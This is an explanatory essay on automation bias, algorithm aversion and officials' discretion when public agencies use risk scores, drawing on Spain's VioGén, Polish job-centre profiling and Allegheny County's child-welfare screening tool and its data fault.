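# Automation bias and officials' discretion when public agencies use AI risk scores

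## Risk scores, automation bias and the discretion of officials

A risk score is a number or category, computed from data, that estimates how likely a bad outcome is for a person, family or area. Public agencies give these scores to officials who must decide quickly, many times a day, whom to investigate, detain, protect or help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on the child-protection hotline see a score from 1 to 20 while they decide whether to investigate a call. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the two statistical models behind the score, which are fitted to the county's past records and estimate each child's chance of being removed from the home and of being reported to the hotline again. Staff see the highest result for any child in the case. In Spain, police who take a complaint of domestic violence answer 35 questions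 on a screen, and a program called VioGén returns one of five risk levels, from "negligible" to "extreme", according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

Agencies are drawn to risk scores partly because their staff face more information and more cases than they can handle. An Allegheny call worker has access to hundreds of items of data about the people in a case, far too many to weigh consistently. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the military police in Seville receive about 20 new cases of gender violence every day and lack the staff to protect all the victims. Agencies also hope for better and more consistent judgments. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites evidence that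 algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, and adds that many governments want to save money and limit staff discretion. But better predictions do not necessarily produce better decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people with a decision tool often do no better than people without one.

### Why an official keeps the last word

Discretion is an official's authority to choose among lawful decisions by judging the particular case. Police officers, social workers and judges all need some of it, because the laws they apply are vague in places, have conflicting goals, and cannot cover every situation. Green discusses the work of the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who called these front-line officials "street-level bureaucrats" and saw a paradox in their work. They must treat everyone alike by following rules set in advance, but they must also respond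 to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other.

A score cannot settle that conflict, because it covers only part of what the decision depends on. In child protection, the decision also depends on what the caller said, whether an investigator has visited recently, and how many investigators are free. A family that was visited last week may well score 19 today, even though a second visit may achieve nothing.

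Discretion also lets an official's prejudices affect decisions, and two families in the same position may get different treatment from two workers on the same shift. Many governments have therefore adopted a compromise, now required by some laws, in which software supplies the estimate and a person makes the decision. Green, who collected 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of public algorithms, argues that this compromise relies on the untested assumption that people can tell when the software is wrong. Most of the research in Green's review suggests that people are bad at recognizing these errors.

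### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning from it, despite available information that the system is wrong. An official who follows a mistaken score when nothing in the case contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. Much of the research concerns pilots in highly automated cockpits. Researchers distinguish omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it.

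The killing of Lobna Hemid in Spain resembles an omission error. In January 2022 she told police near Madrid that her husband, who had just beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack, regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered her answers into VioGén, which rated her "low risk". The police accepted the rating, and she went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later her husband stabbed her to death. Neighbours had heard her screams on the night of the beating, and administrators at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but both told the Times that the police never interviewed them. When her brother-in-law later asked her public lawyer for help, the lawyer said the police would do nothing because the score was low.

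One case cannot establish that officials habitually defer to the score, and Spain's interior ministry defends the system. By its figures, repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, and killings are so rare that nobody can predict them well. Figures in The Star allow a rough check. Of 98 women killed after an assessment, 55 (56%) had a rating of negligible or low, while about 83% of active cases fall into the low-risk group. The figures cover different years, but they suggest that the score does separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones. A low rating still does not mean that a woman is safe, because a group that large will contain many of the deaths even if each woman in it faces a smaller risk.

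Police in Detroit made a commission error when they arrested a man solely because of a facial-recognition match that was plainly incorrect, in what Green describes as the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. The officers acted on the system's output despite having contrary evidence in front of them, which is the same mistake officials can make with a risk score. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called the investigation sloppy. Green objects that this account spares from blame the people who chose to buy and deploy a tool with known weaknesses in identifying Black faces.

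People also err in the other direction, through algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to discount a system's output, typically after seeing it err, even where it predicts better than people do. De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this with a lack of control over the system and a lack of insight into how it works. In experiments, users knowingly gave up some accuracy in exchange for a say in the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that research on automation bias has concentrated on diagnosis, where a true answer exists at the moment of decision (an engine is on fire or it isn't), while research on aversion has concentrated on forecasts of behaviour, where any forecaster, human or machine, will often be wrong. A risk score is a forecast, so one should not assume that officials will tend to defer to it. They may also do some of both, as in selective adherence, where people follow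 a system's advice mainly when it matches a stereotype about the group concerned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, attributes automation bias largely to mental shortcuts that lead users to overlook signs of error or assume that the system's judgment is better than their own. It adds that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are for the result. The report covers general-purpose AI such as chatbots, though much of the evidence it cites comes from older kinds of automation.

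In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures for greenhouse-gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a figure as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong figures. Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or other demographic traits, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The participants were paid a small fee and their decisions did not affect a family or defendant, so the size of the effects may be different in a public agency. Extra work plausibly discourages officials from correcting AI too, because agencies often require more work from those who disagree with it.

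### Three reasons for following a score

An official who follows a risk score may do so out of warranted trust, because the tool has a sound record on similar cases and the official has looked for contrary signs and found none. With automation bias, the official makes the same decision without looking for contrary signs. With enforced reliance, the official follows the score because rules, monitoring or workload make it difficult or risky to depart from it, whether or not the official trusts it.

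Polish job centres show how much agreement with a score can rise when officials are pressed to rely on it. From 2014 a computer program sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics showed that they departed from the program's recommendation in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Mostly they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The 99% agreement rate probably did not reflect trust in the program, since 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work in the government's own evaluation, and 80% wanted the system changed. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human cognition and neglected the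 policies and organisations around the caseworker.

The Spanish figures are harder to interpret. Officers accept VioGén's rating about 95% of the time, a figure the BBC traces to a 2014 study. This could reflect warranted trust, if the ministry is right about the fall in repeat attacks. It could also reflect automation bias, or workload, since in some places one officer looks after more than 100 victims and has little time to build a case for a different rating. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how officers use the tool.

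Training officials to question a risk score may help against automation bias, but it does little for a clerk who already doubts the score and is afraid to say so. That clerk needs time and protection from reprisals. Where trust in the score is warranted, pushing officials to disagree more often would make decisions worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that adherence and trust are "not one and the same", because a worker may believe a score and still depart from it when some other consideration weighs more.

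The causes can also reinforce each other. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a small burden on correcting errors reduced scrutiny, even with no supervisor present. If an agency makes it laborious to depart from a risk score, officials who at first rely on the score because they have to may eventually stop looking for errors at all.

### How firmly a policy can bind an official

Policies differ in what they demand of an official who disagrees with a score. Five degrees cover most arrangements, from the loosest to the tightest:

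- **Optional advice.** The official may consult the score or ignore it.
- **Required consultation.** The official must obtain the score and look at it, but remains free to decide otherwise. Spanish police work roughly this way, with training in when to overrule VioGén.
- **Written reasons for departure.** The official may decide otherwise after putting an explanation on file.
- **A default that needs a supervisor's approval to change.** Under a default rule, a given score sets the decision unless someone acts to change it. In Allegheny County, a call worker needs a supervisor's consent to turn away a call when a child's score for removal from the home is 18 or higher.
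- **Automatic action.** The score triggers the consequence, and an official looks at the case afterwards, if at all.

From the third degree on, an official who disagrees with a score has to fill in a form or ask permission, while one who accepts it does neither, even if accepting it is a mistake. An agency could balance this by asking for reasons in both cases, though that would add paperwork.

Officials may have more or less discretion in practice than they have on paper. Poland's system was designed to be advisory, but AlgorithmWatch found that in many job centres the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others it was one part of a broader interview. A strict rule that discourages officials from disagreeing with a score will prevent harm if they tend to be wrong when they disagree, and Green thinks they usually are. Whether that is true of a given agency depends on which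 cases its officials override, and the number of overrides does not show this.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose a tool flags 100 cases for action in each of two offices. In each office, 60 cases warrant action and 40 are false alarms. Each office overrides the tool 20 times. Office A drops 18 false alarms and 2 real cases, while Office B drops 4 false alarms and 16 real cases.

| Result for 100 flagged cases | No overrides | Office A | Office B |
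|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases acted on | 60 | 58 | 44 |
| Real cases dropped | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| False alarms acted on | 40 | 22 | 36 |
| False alarms dropped | 0 | 18 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 60 | 76 | 48 |

Both offices report an override rate of 20%, but Office A's overrides produce 16 more correct decisions than the tool alone would have, and Office B's produce 12 fewer. Office B would have done better to choose its 20 overrides at random, which would have left 56 correct decisions on average. Different priorities cannot justify Office B's results, because it catches fewer real cases than Office A and also burdens more families without cause.

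The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no decision, because every override turns a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases and officials override it in a share *o*, their final accuracy can lie anywhere from *a* − *o* to *a* + *o*, provided *o* is no greater than either *a* or 1 − *a*. In the example, the range runs from 40% to 80%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case, in which people who follow a tool two-thirds of the time, when it is right two-thirds of the time, may get anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of their decisions correct.

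Researchers have proposed measures that don't rely on agreement rates alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows a recommendation from how well that person distinguishes between cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. By these definitions, Office A has 22 instances of over-reliance and 2 of under-reliance, while Office B has 36 and 16. Some of the official guidance in Green's survey uses agreement instead, and warns that a decision is effectively automated if the human agrees too often. That test cannot distinguish the two offices because their agreement rates are the same.

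An agency can count overrides from its own database, but to judge whether they were correct, it must know what happened in the cases it dropped, which it chose not to investigate. The table also leaves out every case that the tool never flagged. Omission errors occur in this group, when an official misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and they are not included in override counts.

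## Allegheny County's default rule and its effect on workers' understanding and trust

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse. The tool can affect decisions only in a second category, General Protective Services, where the county may decline to investigate. Reports of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use usually fall into this category, which accounted for 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

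### From the phone call to the decision

A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in the county's records, and enters the allegation and the names of the children, parents, alleged perpetrators and other people in the household. The screener then runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor reads the report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the decision. If the supervisor chooses to investigate, the case goes to a caseworker in a regional office, who visits the family and never sees the score.

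The tool uses records about everyone named in the report, including earlier contact with child protection, time in jail, juvenile probation and use of mental-health services. Race is not an input, but the county acknowledges that some inputs, such as criminal history, correlate with it.

The tool's first version predicted the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and the risk of a repeat report within two years if it did not. The county dropped the repeat-report prediction in November 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' report on the second version, explains that a high score for repeat reports could simply mean that parents were fighting over custody and kept calling the hotline. The new version also stopped using records of public benefits, which had changed since the researchers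 built the model, and added birth records and the type of allegation. The county had originally left out the allegation, reasoning that screeners could judge it themselves while the tool estimated longer-term risk. It changed this because screeners asked it to and had more confidence in a score that included the allegation.

The score ranks children by predicted risk of removal. Each step from 1 to 20 covers 5% of the cases the developers studied, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top 5%. It does not give the probability of removal. In the county's older data, courts removed about half of a group of highest-risk children within two years of an investigation, compared with 1% of the lowest-risk children. Given a random pair of children, one whom a court later removed and one who stayed at home, the second version gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time. That is useful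 for sorting thousands of reports, but it still puts many individual cases in the wrong order.

### What the default rules require

The county has attached default rules to the score from the beginning, and has changed them twice.

| In force | Scores and ages | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 ("mandatory screen-in") | Removal score of 18 or more | Investigate |
| From November 2018 (high-risk protocol) | Highest score 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | Investigate |
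| November 2018 to October 2019 (low-risk protocol) | Highest score 10 or less, all children 12 or older | Do not investigate |
| From October 2019 (low-risk protocol, widened) | Highest score 12 or less, all children 7 or older | Do not investigate |

Only the removal score could trigger the original rule, but the screen showed the higher of the two predictions, so a screener could see a 19 on a report that the rule did not cover. The county chose the threshold to catch as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of a fatal or near-fatal injury from abuse.

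Under the later protocols, the screener sees a message such as "High-Risk Protocol" and no number. To turn away a high-risk report, the supervisor must override the default and justify the decision in writing. For reports that meet neither protocol's conditions, staff see the score on a bar running from green to red and decide without a recommendation. In early 2019, the high-risk protocol covered 24% of reports and the low-risk protocol covered 4%, leaving 72% with no default.

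The rules now in force appear to be the high-risk protocol of 2018 and the wider low-risk protocol of 2019, both of which Allegheny County DHS described as current in an April 2024 research summary. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the same score limits for the most recent protocols, except that it puts the first low-risk limit at 9 instead of 10. It identifies the third version of the model, introduced in July 2019, as the latest. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use but gives no thresholds. Published accounts also differ on whether the high-risk protocol applies to a child of exactly 16.

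### How often supervisors override

"Mandatory" was a misleading name for the first rule. Allegheny County DHS says that supervisors have full discretion whatever the score, and its figures support this. Between December 2016 and November 2018, supervisors investigated 61% of the reports marked mandatory and overrode the rule for the other 39%. They also investigated 31% of the reports with low scores. An earlier study, cited in the county's 2024 summary, found that supervisors overrode the mandatory rule less often, about a quarter of the time. The Polish clerks, by comparison, almost never departed from their program's recommendation.

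The county did not see all these overrides as a good use of professional judgment. In 2019 it wrote that its defaults had produced "only minimal additional concurrence with the model" and that it was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. In 2024 it still said that supervisors "regularly" override the defaults, but it gave no rate.

Decisions moved towards the score in the later period. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a Stanford comparison of about 31,000 children reported before the tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Lower-risk children became less likely to be investigated and higher-risk children substantially more likely, while the overall investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that investigations increased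 mainly at the highest scores, where the default applies. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool. Neither comparison can separate the effect of seeing a score from the effect of the rule attached to it, because the county introduced them together.

### What staff knew about the tool

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) studied how county staff worked with the tool after the county had used it for about five years. The researchers visited the office twice within two weeks and spent about 37.5 hours on observation and interviews. They interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and observed the screeners and two of the supervisors at work. During the visits, the screeners took 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and the two supervisors made 14 decisions in an hour and a half.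 Participants explained their thinking aloud as they made decisions.

Two or three researchers then coded each person's material, producing 1,529 codes that the team grouped in stages into four themes: what workers knew about a case that the tool did not, what they believed about the tool, organisational pressures, and the gap between the tool's predictions and the workers' own aims. This method is good for learning how people reason and what bothers them, but it cannot show how common a view is. The 21 observed decisions are also too few to show reliably how often pressure changes a decision.

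Most of the 13 knew very little about how the tool worked. The screen showed them a number or a protocol message without giving reasons for it. They remembered some training years earlier on how to run the tool and read the score, but few could recall being told which data it used or how much each item counted. One screener asked the interviewer to explain the tool.

Screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored families. They would read up on a family and bet on the score before running the tool. They discussed surprising results with colleagues across the room, although the official procedure assigns one screener and one supervisor to a case. Some ran a case twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much the score changed.

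Staff were right about much of what affects the score, including that earlier reports and a very young alleged victim tend to raise it. They also thought that naming more people always raised the score, but although additional parents, alleged perpetrators and victims raise it, additional children lower it. Several still thought that public assistance counted against a family, years after the county had removed those records from the model. One screener said that the allegation had no effect, but when the screener re-ran an old case with new allegations of neglect and drug use, the score went up.

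Before November 2018, the tool did use benefits records and did ignore the allegation, so those last two beliefs would have been closer to the truth then. Even so, receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families. Staff who learned the tool by experience could have carried these beliefs over after it changed. The mistake about allegations is more awkward for the county, which had added them to win its staff's confidence. It could also distort decisions, because a screener who doesn't know that the score already includes the allegation may count it twice, once in the score and again when considering the allegation alongside it.

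Some scores changed for no visible reason. One supervisor ran a case several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7, with no apparent change in the data. The researchers do not give a cause. The tool uses records that other parts of the county keep updating, so those records may have changed between runs, but the supervisor could not check. Experiences like this led some workers to consider the tool unreliable, and one compared relying on it to religious faith.

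In an earlier survey, staff reported a much better understanding of the score. In February 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS, 94% of the call screeners who responded said they understood what the score predicted and how it should inform their decisions, and 89% said they understood the data behind it. Half were confident in its ability to assess risk. The county had about two dozen screener posts, so these percentages describe a small number of people. The survey also asked screeners to rate their own understanding, while Kawakami and colleagues could compare what staff believed with the published model. A screener could know that the score predicts removal from home without knowing what would lower it from 14 to 7.

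### The fear that staff would game the score

The county deliberately withheld the details because, according to Kawakami and colleagues, the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who understood it would enter information in whatever way produced the score they wanted.

Screeners can influence the score because they choose the category of allegation and decide whom to add to a report. One participant already avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them, for fear of raising the score unfairly. If enough screeners adjust their entries this way, an 18 from one will no longer mean the same as an 18 from another, and the developers' accuracy tests will no longer describe the tool in use.

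But secrecy offered little protection. The developers' report has been public since 2019 and lists the weighted variables, so a screener who wanted to game the tool could look them up. A screener who hadn't read the report could learn much the same by leaving out a relative and running the case again. However, most of the inputs come from stored records that screeners can't change, and altering the rest would mean filing an inaccurate report. The county also keeps past scores for quality checks and could search them for suspicious re-runs.

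The default rule creates much of the motive for gaming the score. A screener who disagrees with a purely advisory score can ignore it. To override a score of 18, however, the screener needs a supervisor to write a justification that managers will review, so getting the score down to 17 may look easier. If overriding were less trouble, staff would have less reason to manipulate the score, and the county would have less reason to withhold information about the tool from them. By April 2024, Allegheny County DHS was planning an introductory training module on the science behind the tool, so it evidently no longer thought that staff should know as little as possible.

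### Pressure to agree

Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that, at monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory rule. Staff did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but in some months they felt they had exceeded it. Some said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgment. One participant described helping screeners who asked whether they really had to recommend an investigation when the score was high but the allegation minor, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

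This is enforced reliance, and it extended to cases the rule did not cover. One screener said in an interview that the tool had never changed their recommendation. But during observations, the same screener was about to recommend turning a report away, saw a high score and switched to recommending an investigation, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below the threshold for the default. Interviews alone would have missed this, and they may have missed other cases in which staff underestimated the tool's influence.

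The written justification for an override was meant to make people stop and think, but staff found it tedious and saw little point in it. They could also use the text box to report scores that looked wrong, but one supervisor said these reports usually went unacknowledged. Staff often felt that the replies they did get defended the score and dismissed the objection, and some stopped writing reports. They also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, and they discussed its faults with each other less often. Greater familiarity could explain some of that change, but staff also attributed it to losing hope that anyone would act on what they said.

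The county had reasons to monitor its hotline. In late 2017, when the hotline was short of staff and overwhelmed with calls, screeners began sorting reports into piles by how serious they sounded before running the tool. A week or two later, some reports in the least serious pile turned out to be high-risk. No frontline manager had reported the practice, and the county admits it was lucky to notice. It responded by tracking how long reports waited for a score and a decision.

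Checking that staff run the tool is different from counting how often they disagree with it. Workers who are told only that they override the tool too often learn to agree with it more. It is more useful to tell screeners which kinds of override improve decisions and which make them worse, as the 2024 summary proposes.

Pressure was one reason workers agreed with the score, but all four supervisors and four of the nine screeners also said that it helped when they were unsure what to do. One screener found it a useful check on personal prejudice in cases such as a dirty house, where it is hard to tell whether the child is in danger or the family just has different standards.

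### A two-year forecast and a decision for today

Many of the disagreements were about what the score predicts. Staff mainly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the tool estimates the chance of removal over the next two years. The developers chose the longer period because they thought staff concentrated too much on the immediate allegation. Some of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were willing to consider longer-term risk but did not know how they were supposed to combine it with the rest of the case. Others thought it had no place in a screening decision.

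One supervisor described a teenager of 15 or 16 whom someone has reported only for missing school. The score may be high because the family has a long history with county services, but the supervisor saw nothing in the report to suggest danger. The county mentions similar cases when it explains why supervisors followed the mandatory rule only 61% of the time. It says many of the children are older and the allegations don't feel like abuse or neglect to staff. But it maintains that these children are at risk, and cites hospital records. Among children with a removal score of 20, 0.65% had a hospital visit for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03% of those with a score of 1.

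The supervisor and the county may both be right. A teenager can be at serious risk over the next two years without being in immediate danger from a parent. The county also says it should look for ways to divert such teenagers from child protection into other support. If they need that support instead, the default sends them to the wrong service, and a supervisor who overrides it has not necessarily misunderstood the risk.

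Staff also questioned whether removal is a fair measure of danger. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement was bound to raise the risk of removal, since "we're the only ones that can remove the children". Allegheny County DHS responds that a judge decides on removal, with lawyers representing the parents, the children and the county. This only partly answers the objection, because a family normally comes before the judge after the agency has investigated it.

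Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that a model like theirs might predict the child-protection system's reactions instead of harm to children, and they also used hospital records. The odds of a hospital visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports. The link was weaker for Black children (1.23 times) than for other children (1.60 times). So the score picks up harm that child-protection staff do not record, though unevenly. That makes it relevant to the screening decision, but a correlation with later injuries does not show whether investigating now would prevent one.

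### Explaining the decision to the caseworker

A supervisor who orders an investigation because of the default passes the case to a caseworker who cannot see the score that triggered it. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that caseworkers had complained about such cases, and that the position was "tricky" because the decision was hard to explain. Citing the "high-risk protocol" would explain little, since the caseworker still would not know which child is at risk, what the danger is, or what to look for in the home.

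The county hides the score from caseworkers so that it cannot influence what they conclude about a family. This is reasonable because a caseworker who knows that a family scored 20 may see danger in things that would otherwise seem ordinary, and the investigation's findings would then appear to confirm the score. In 2019 the county considered letting some managers outside the hotline see the score, but according to the 2024 summary, no investigator or caseworker ever sees it.

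Lifting this restriction would not have solved the supervisor's problem, because the supervisor did not know what had produced the score either. Specific facts from the record would help more. A supervisor could, for example, tell a caseworker about four earlier reports about the same toddler without mentioning the score. Four of the 13 participants wanted the tool to help them justify decisions to the people affected. Families have even less information than caseworkers, since neither they nor their lawyers may know the score, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Pulitzer Center.

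Caseworkers also exerted some pressure, in the opposite direction from the analytics team. While the researchers watched, the supervisor who found it hard to explain decisions turned away a report with a score of 13 because she thought it better not to burden caseworkers with it. One screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if staff always followed the tool's suggestions. But under the first version, the county investigated 41.4% of reports, down from 45.5% in a comparable year before the tool, though staff were overriding more than a third of the mandatory cases at the time.

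### Whether the rule lowered trust

Kawakami and colleagues provide good evidence that the default rule and the monitoring led some staff to agree with scores they did not believe. Their evidence that the rule made staff trust the tool less is much weaker, because they did not measure trust before and after a change in the rule or study a comparison office that used the same tool without the rule. The staff they met also faced secrecy, monitoring, and a prediction that did not match their task, any of which could have damaged trust without a default.

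Reports with middling scores offer a partial comparison, because no default applies to them. Staff found scores between about 10 and 14 the hardest to use and generally disregarded them. One screener quoted supervisors cursing the "yellow reports", named after the colour of the bar. The lack of explanation and the mismatched prediction therefore seem enough to make people discount a score even when no default constrains them. The comparison is rough because a middling score is less informative about a child than an extreme one, and staff may have felt watched in these cases too.

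The earlier survey does not show whether the mandatory rule affected screeners' trust in the tool. Half of them did not express confidence in it in early 2017, but the rule had been in place since the first day, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Their doubts at that stage seem to have been about the tool's failure to allow for individual circumstances, such as a family getting help and improving. The county's account of the survey does not mention the rule as a cause.

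Distrust may also have led to tighter rules. The county was considering a stronger approach in 2019 because staff kept overriding the tool, and it widened the low-risk protocol that October. If firmer defaults also make staff more resentful, distrust and tighter rules would reinforce each other, and interviews conducted at one point in time could not show which came first. Finding out how much of the distrust comes from the default would require surveying the same staff before and after a rule change, or comparing the county with an agency that provides a similar score only as advice.

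## The scoring fault in Allegheny County and what overrides corrected

An override improves a decision only if the official knows something that the score leaves out or gets wrong. For well over a year, Allegheny County's screening tool often displayed the wrong score, and the screeners did not know. This episode provides some of the best evidence against Green's view that people are bad at spotting a system's errors.

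### How the wrong scores arose

When a screener ran the tool, it looked up the people on the report in the county's databases and turned their records into inputs for the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that some of these lookups wrongly returned a zero. The model could then score a family with a long history as if it had none, which usually made the score too low. A false zero could also make a score too high, because some inputs, such as receiving benefits, lowered the score for many families.

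The county later reran the model with the right inputs, so each report has a displayed score, which staff saw at the time, and a corrected score. A few differences between the two scores were not caused by the fault. For example, the records may have named a different alleged perpetrator by the time of the rerun.

In a later paper, De-Arteaga and colleagues give counts for 10,946 reports on which staff had a choice. The displayed score exactly matched the correct one in only 22% of them. It was too low in 53% and too high in 24%. Only 10% of cases were off by more than five points, but even a small error can push a score across a threshold. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the "mandatory screen-in" label, 1,958 (69%) appeared without it. Another 41 carried the label when they should not have.

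Published accounts disagree about when the fault ended. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the county fixed it in February 2019. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) treats the displayed scores as correct from the end of 2017. The two Chengs are different people. If the later date is right, the fault lasted two and a half years and continued after the first version of the tool was replaced.

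### Why the fault works as a test

A screener who sees a score of 18 and recommends an investigation may be following the score, or may have reached the same conclusion from the call and the family's records.

The fault helps separate these explanations. Suppose two families both show a score of 12. The first family's corrected score is also 12, but the second's is 18 because the tool missed part of its history. If screeners follow only the score, they will investigate both kinds of family equally often. If they also use what they have heard and read, they will investigate the second kind more often. The same comparison works for scores that are too high. Screeners did not know about the fault, so they could not have been routinely adjusting for it.

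No agency could ethically give screeners wrong scores on purpose, so an accident like this is probably the only way to run the test on real cases. But the fault did not affect families at random. A false zero changes nothing for a family with no records, so the families with wrong scores already differed from the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case. Neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they could not work out how it would have affected earlier reports.

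The fault was also a fairly easy test for screeners, because the correct records were still in the county's database and they could open them. The results therefore show whether people make up for data missing from a score when they can see that data themselves. They are much weaker evidence of whether people can tell when a model with correct data has scored a family wrongly. The corrected score is also an estimate, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong.

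### What staff did with the wrong scores

The 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers January 2015 to December 2017. The county began using the tool in August 2016. The study includes 11,802 reports, after excluding those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

The tool changed which reports staff investigated, although the overall share stayed at about 45%. Among reports whose corrected score would have made investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp jump in the month the tool was introduced.

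However, they did not simply follow the displayed score, and many of the low-scoring reports they investigated should have scored higher. When a displayed score between 11 and 15 was too low, they investigated almost 60% of reports, compared with about 30% when a score in that range was correct or too high. They also investigated around 30% of the reports with the very lowest displayed scores, but very few of those with the lowest corrected scores.

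The caseworkers' later decisions suggest that these were good choices. After an investigation, the county may accept a family for services. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, it accepted more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Caseworkers never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly. But acceptance for services is still the agency's own judgment, and there is no such check on the reports that staff turned away.

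The later paper by De-Arteaga and colleagues makes a stricter comparison between reports with the same corrected score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Reports whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of being investigated as reports with a correct display, although staff would have investigated fewer of them if they had followed the display. Once investigated, these families also had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. They seem to have been at greater risk than even the corrected score indicated, and staff responded to that.

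A screener who ignored the score and read the file carefully would have made the same decisions without noticing that the score was wrong. The jump in August 2016 shows that staff did not ignore the tool altogether, but how it influenced them is unclear. Among reports that should have been labelled mandatory, they investigated about the same share with the label as without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most of the unlabelled reports still displayed fairly high scores. They also suggest that the tool may have led staff to pay more attention to family history in general. If so, part of its effect came from changing what screeners looked for in the records, which a wrong score would not have undone.

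### Scores that were too high

Staff were much less successful at correcting scores that were too high. In the 2020 study, they investigated reports in most score ranges at similar rates whether the displayed score was correct or too high. The exception was at the top, where staff investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label but 57% of those given it by mistake.

That apparent correction probably rests on very few cases. The later paper counts only 41 wrongly labelled reports. With a sample of that size, an observed rate of 57% is compatible with a true rate from about 40% to just over 70%.

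The stricter comparison in the later paper suggests the opposite. A wrong label seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those families seemed less likely to need services afterwards. Neither result met the paper's threshold for statistical significance, and the authors call them only a hint of automation bias. The results could equally reflect enforced reliance. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn away a report with the label, so some may have followed a label they doubted.

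Cheng and Chouldechova measured the same imbalance across 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018. They compared reports with the same displayed score and similar allegations, family members and other details. Staff were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. The likelihood of an investigation was less than 4 points lower when the score was too high.

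One explanation is that scores that are too low are easier to spot. A screener who sees a score of 6 and then finds five earlier reports in the file has a clear reason to doubt the score. The file of a family whose score is too high may contain nothing so obvious. Cheng and Chouldechova also suggest that staff may prefer an unnecessary investigation to a missed child. In either case, the burden fell on families who faced an investigation because their scores were too high.

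### Whether experience helped

Many of the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether their results depended on this, since newer staff had less practice at judging a family from the raw records. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. The 16 junior screeners had started later and had also handled at least 300 reports each. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

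Experience made no clear difference to how well screeners compensated for the fault. For reports without the mandatory label, a displayed score that was too low raised the chance of an investigation by about 14 percentage points among senior and temporary screeners and 15 points among junior screeners.

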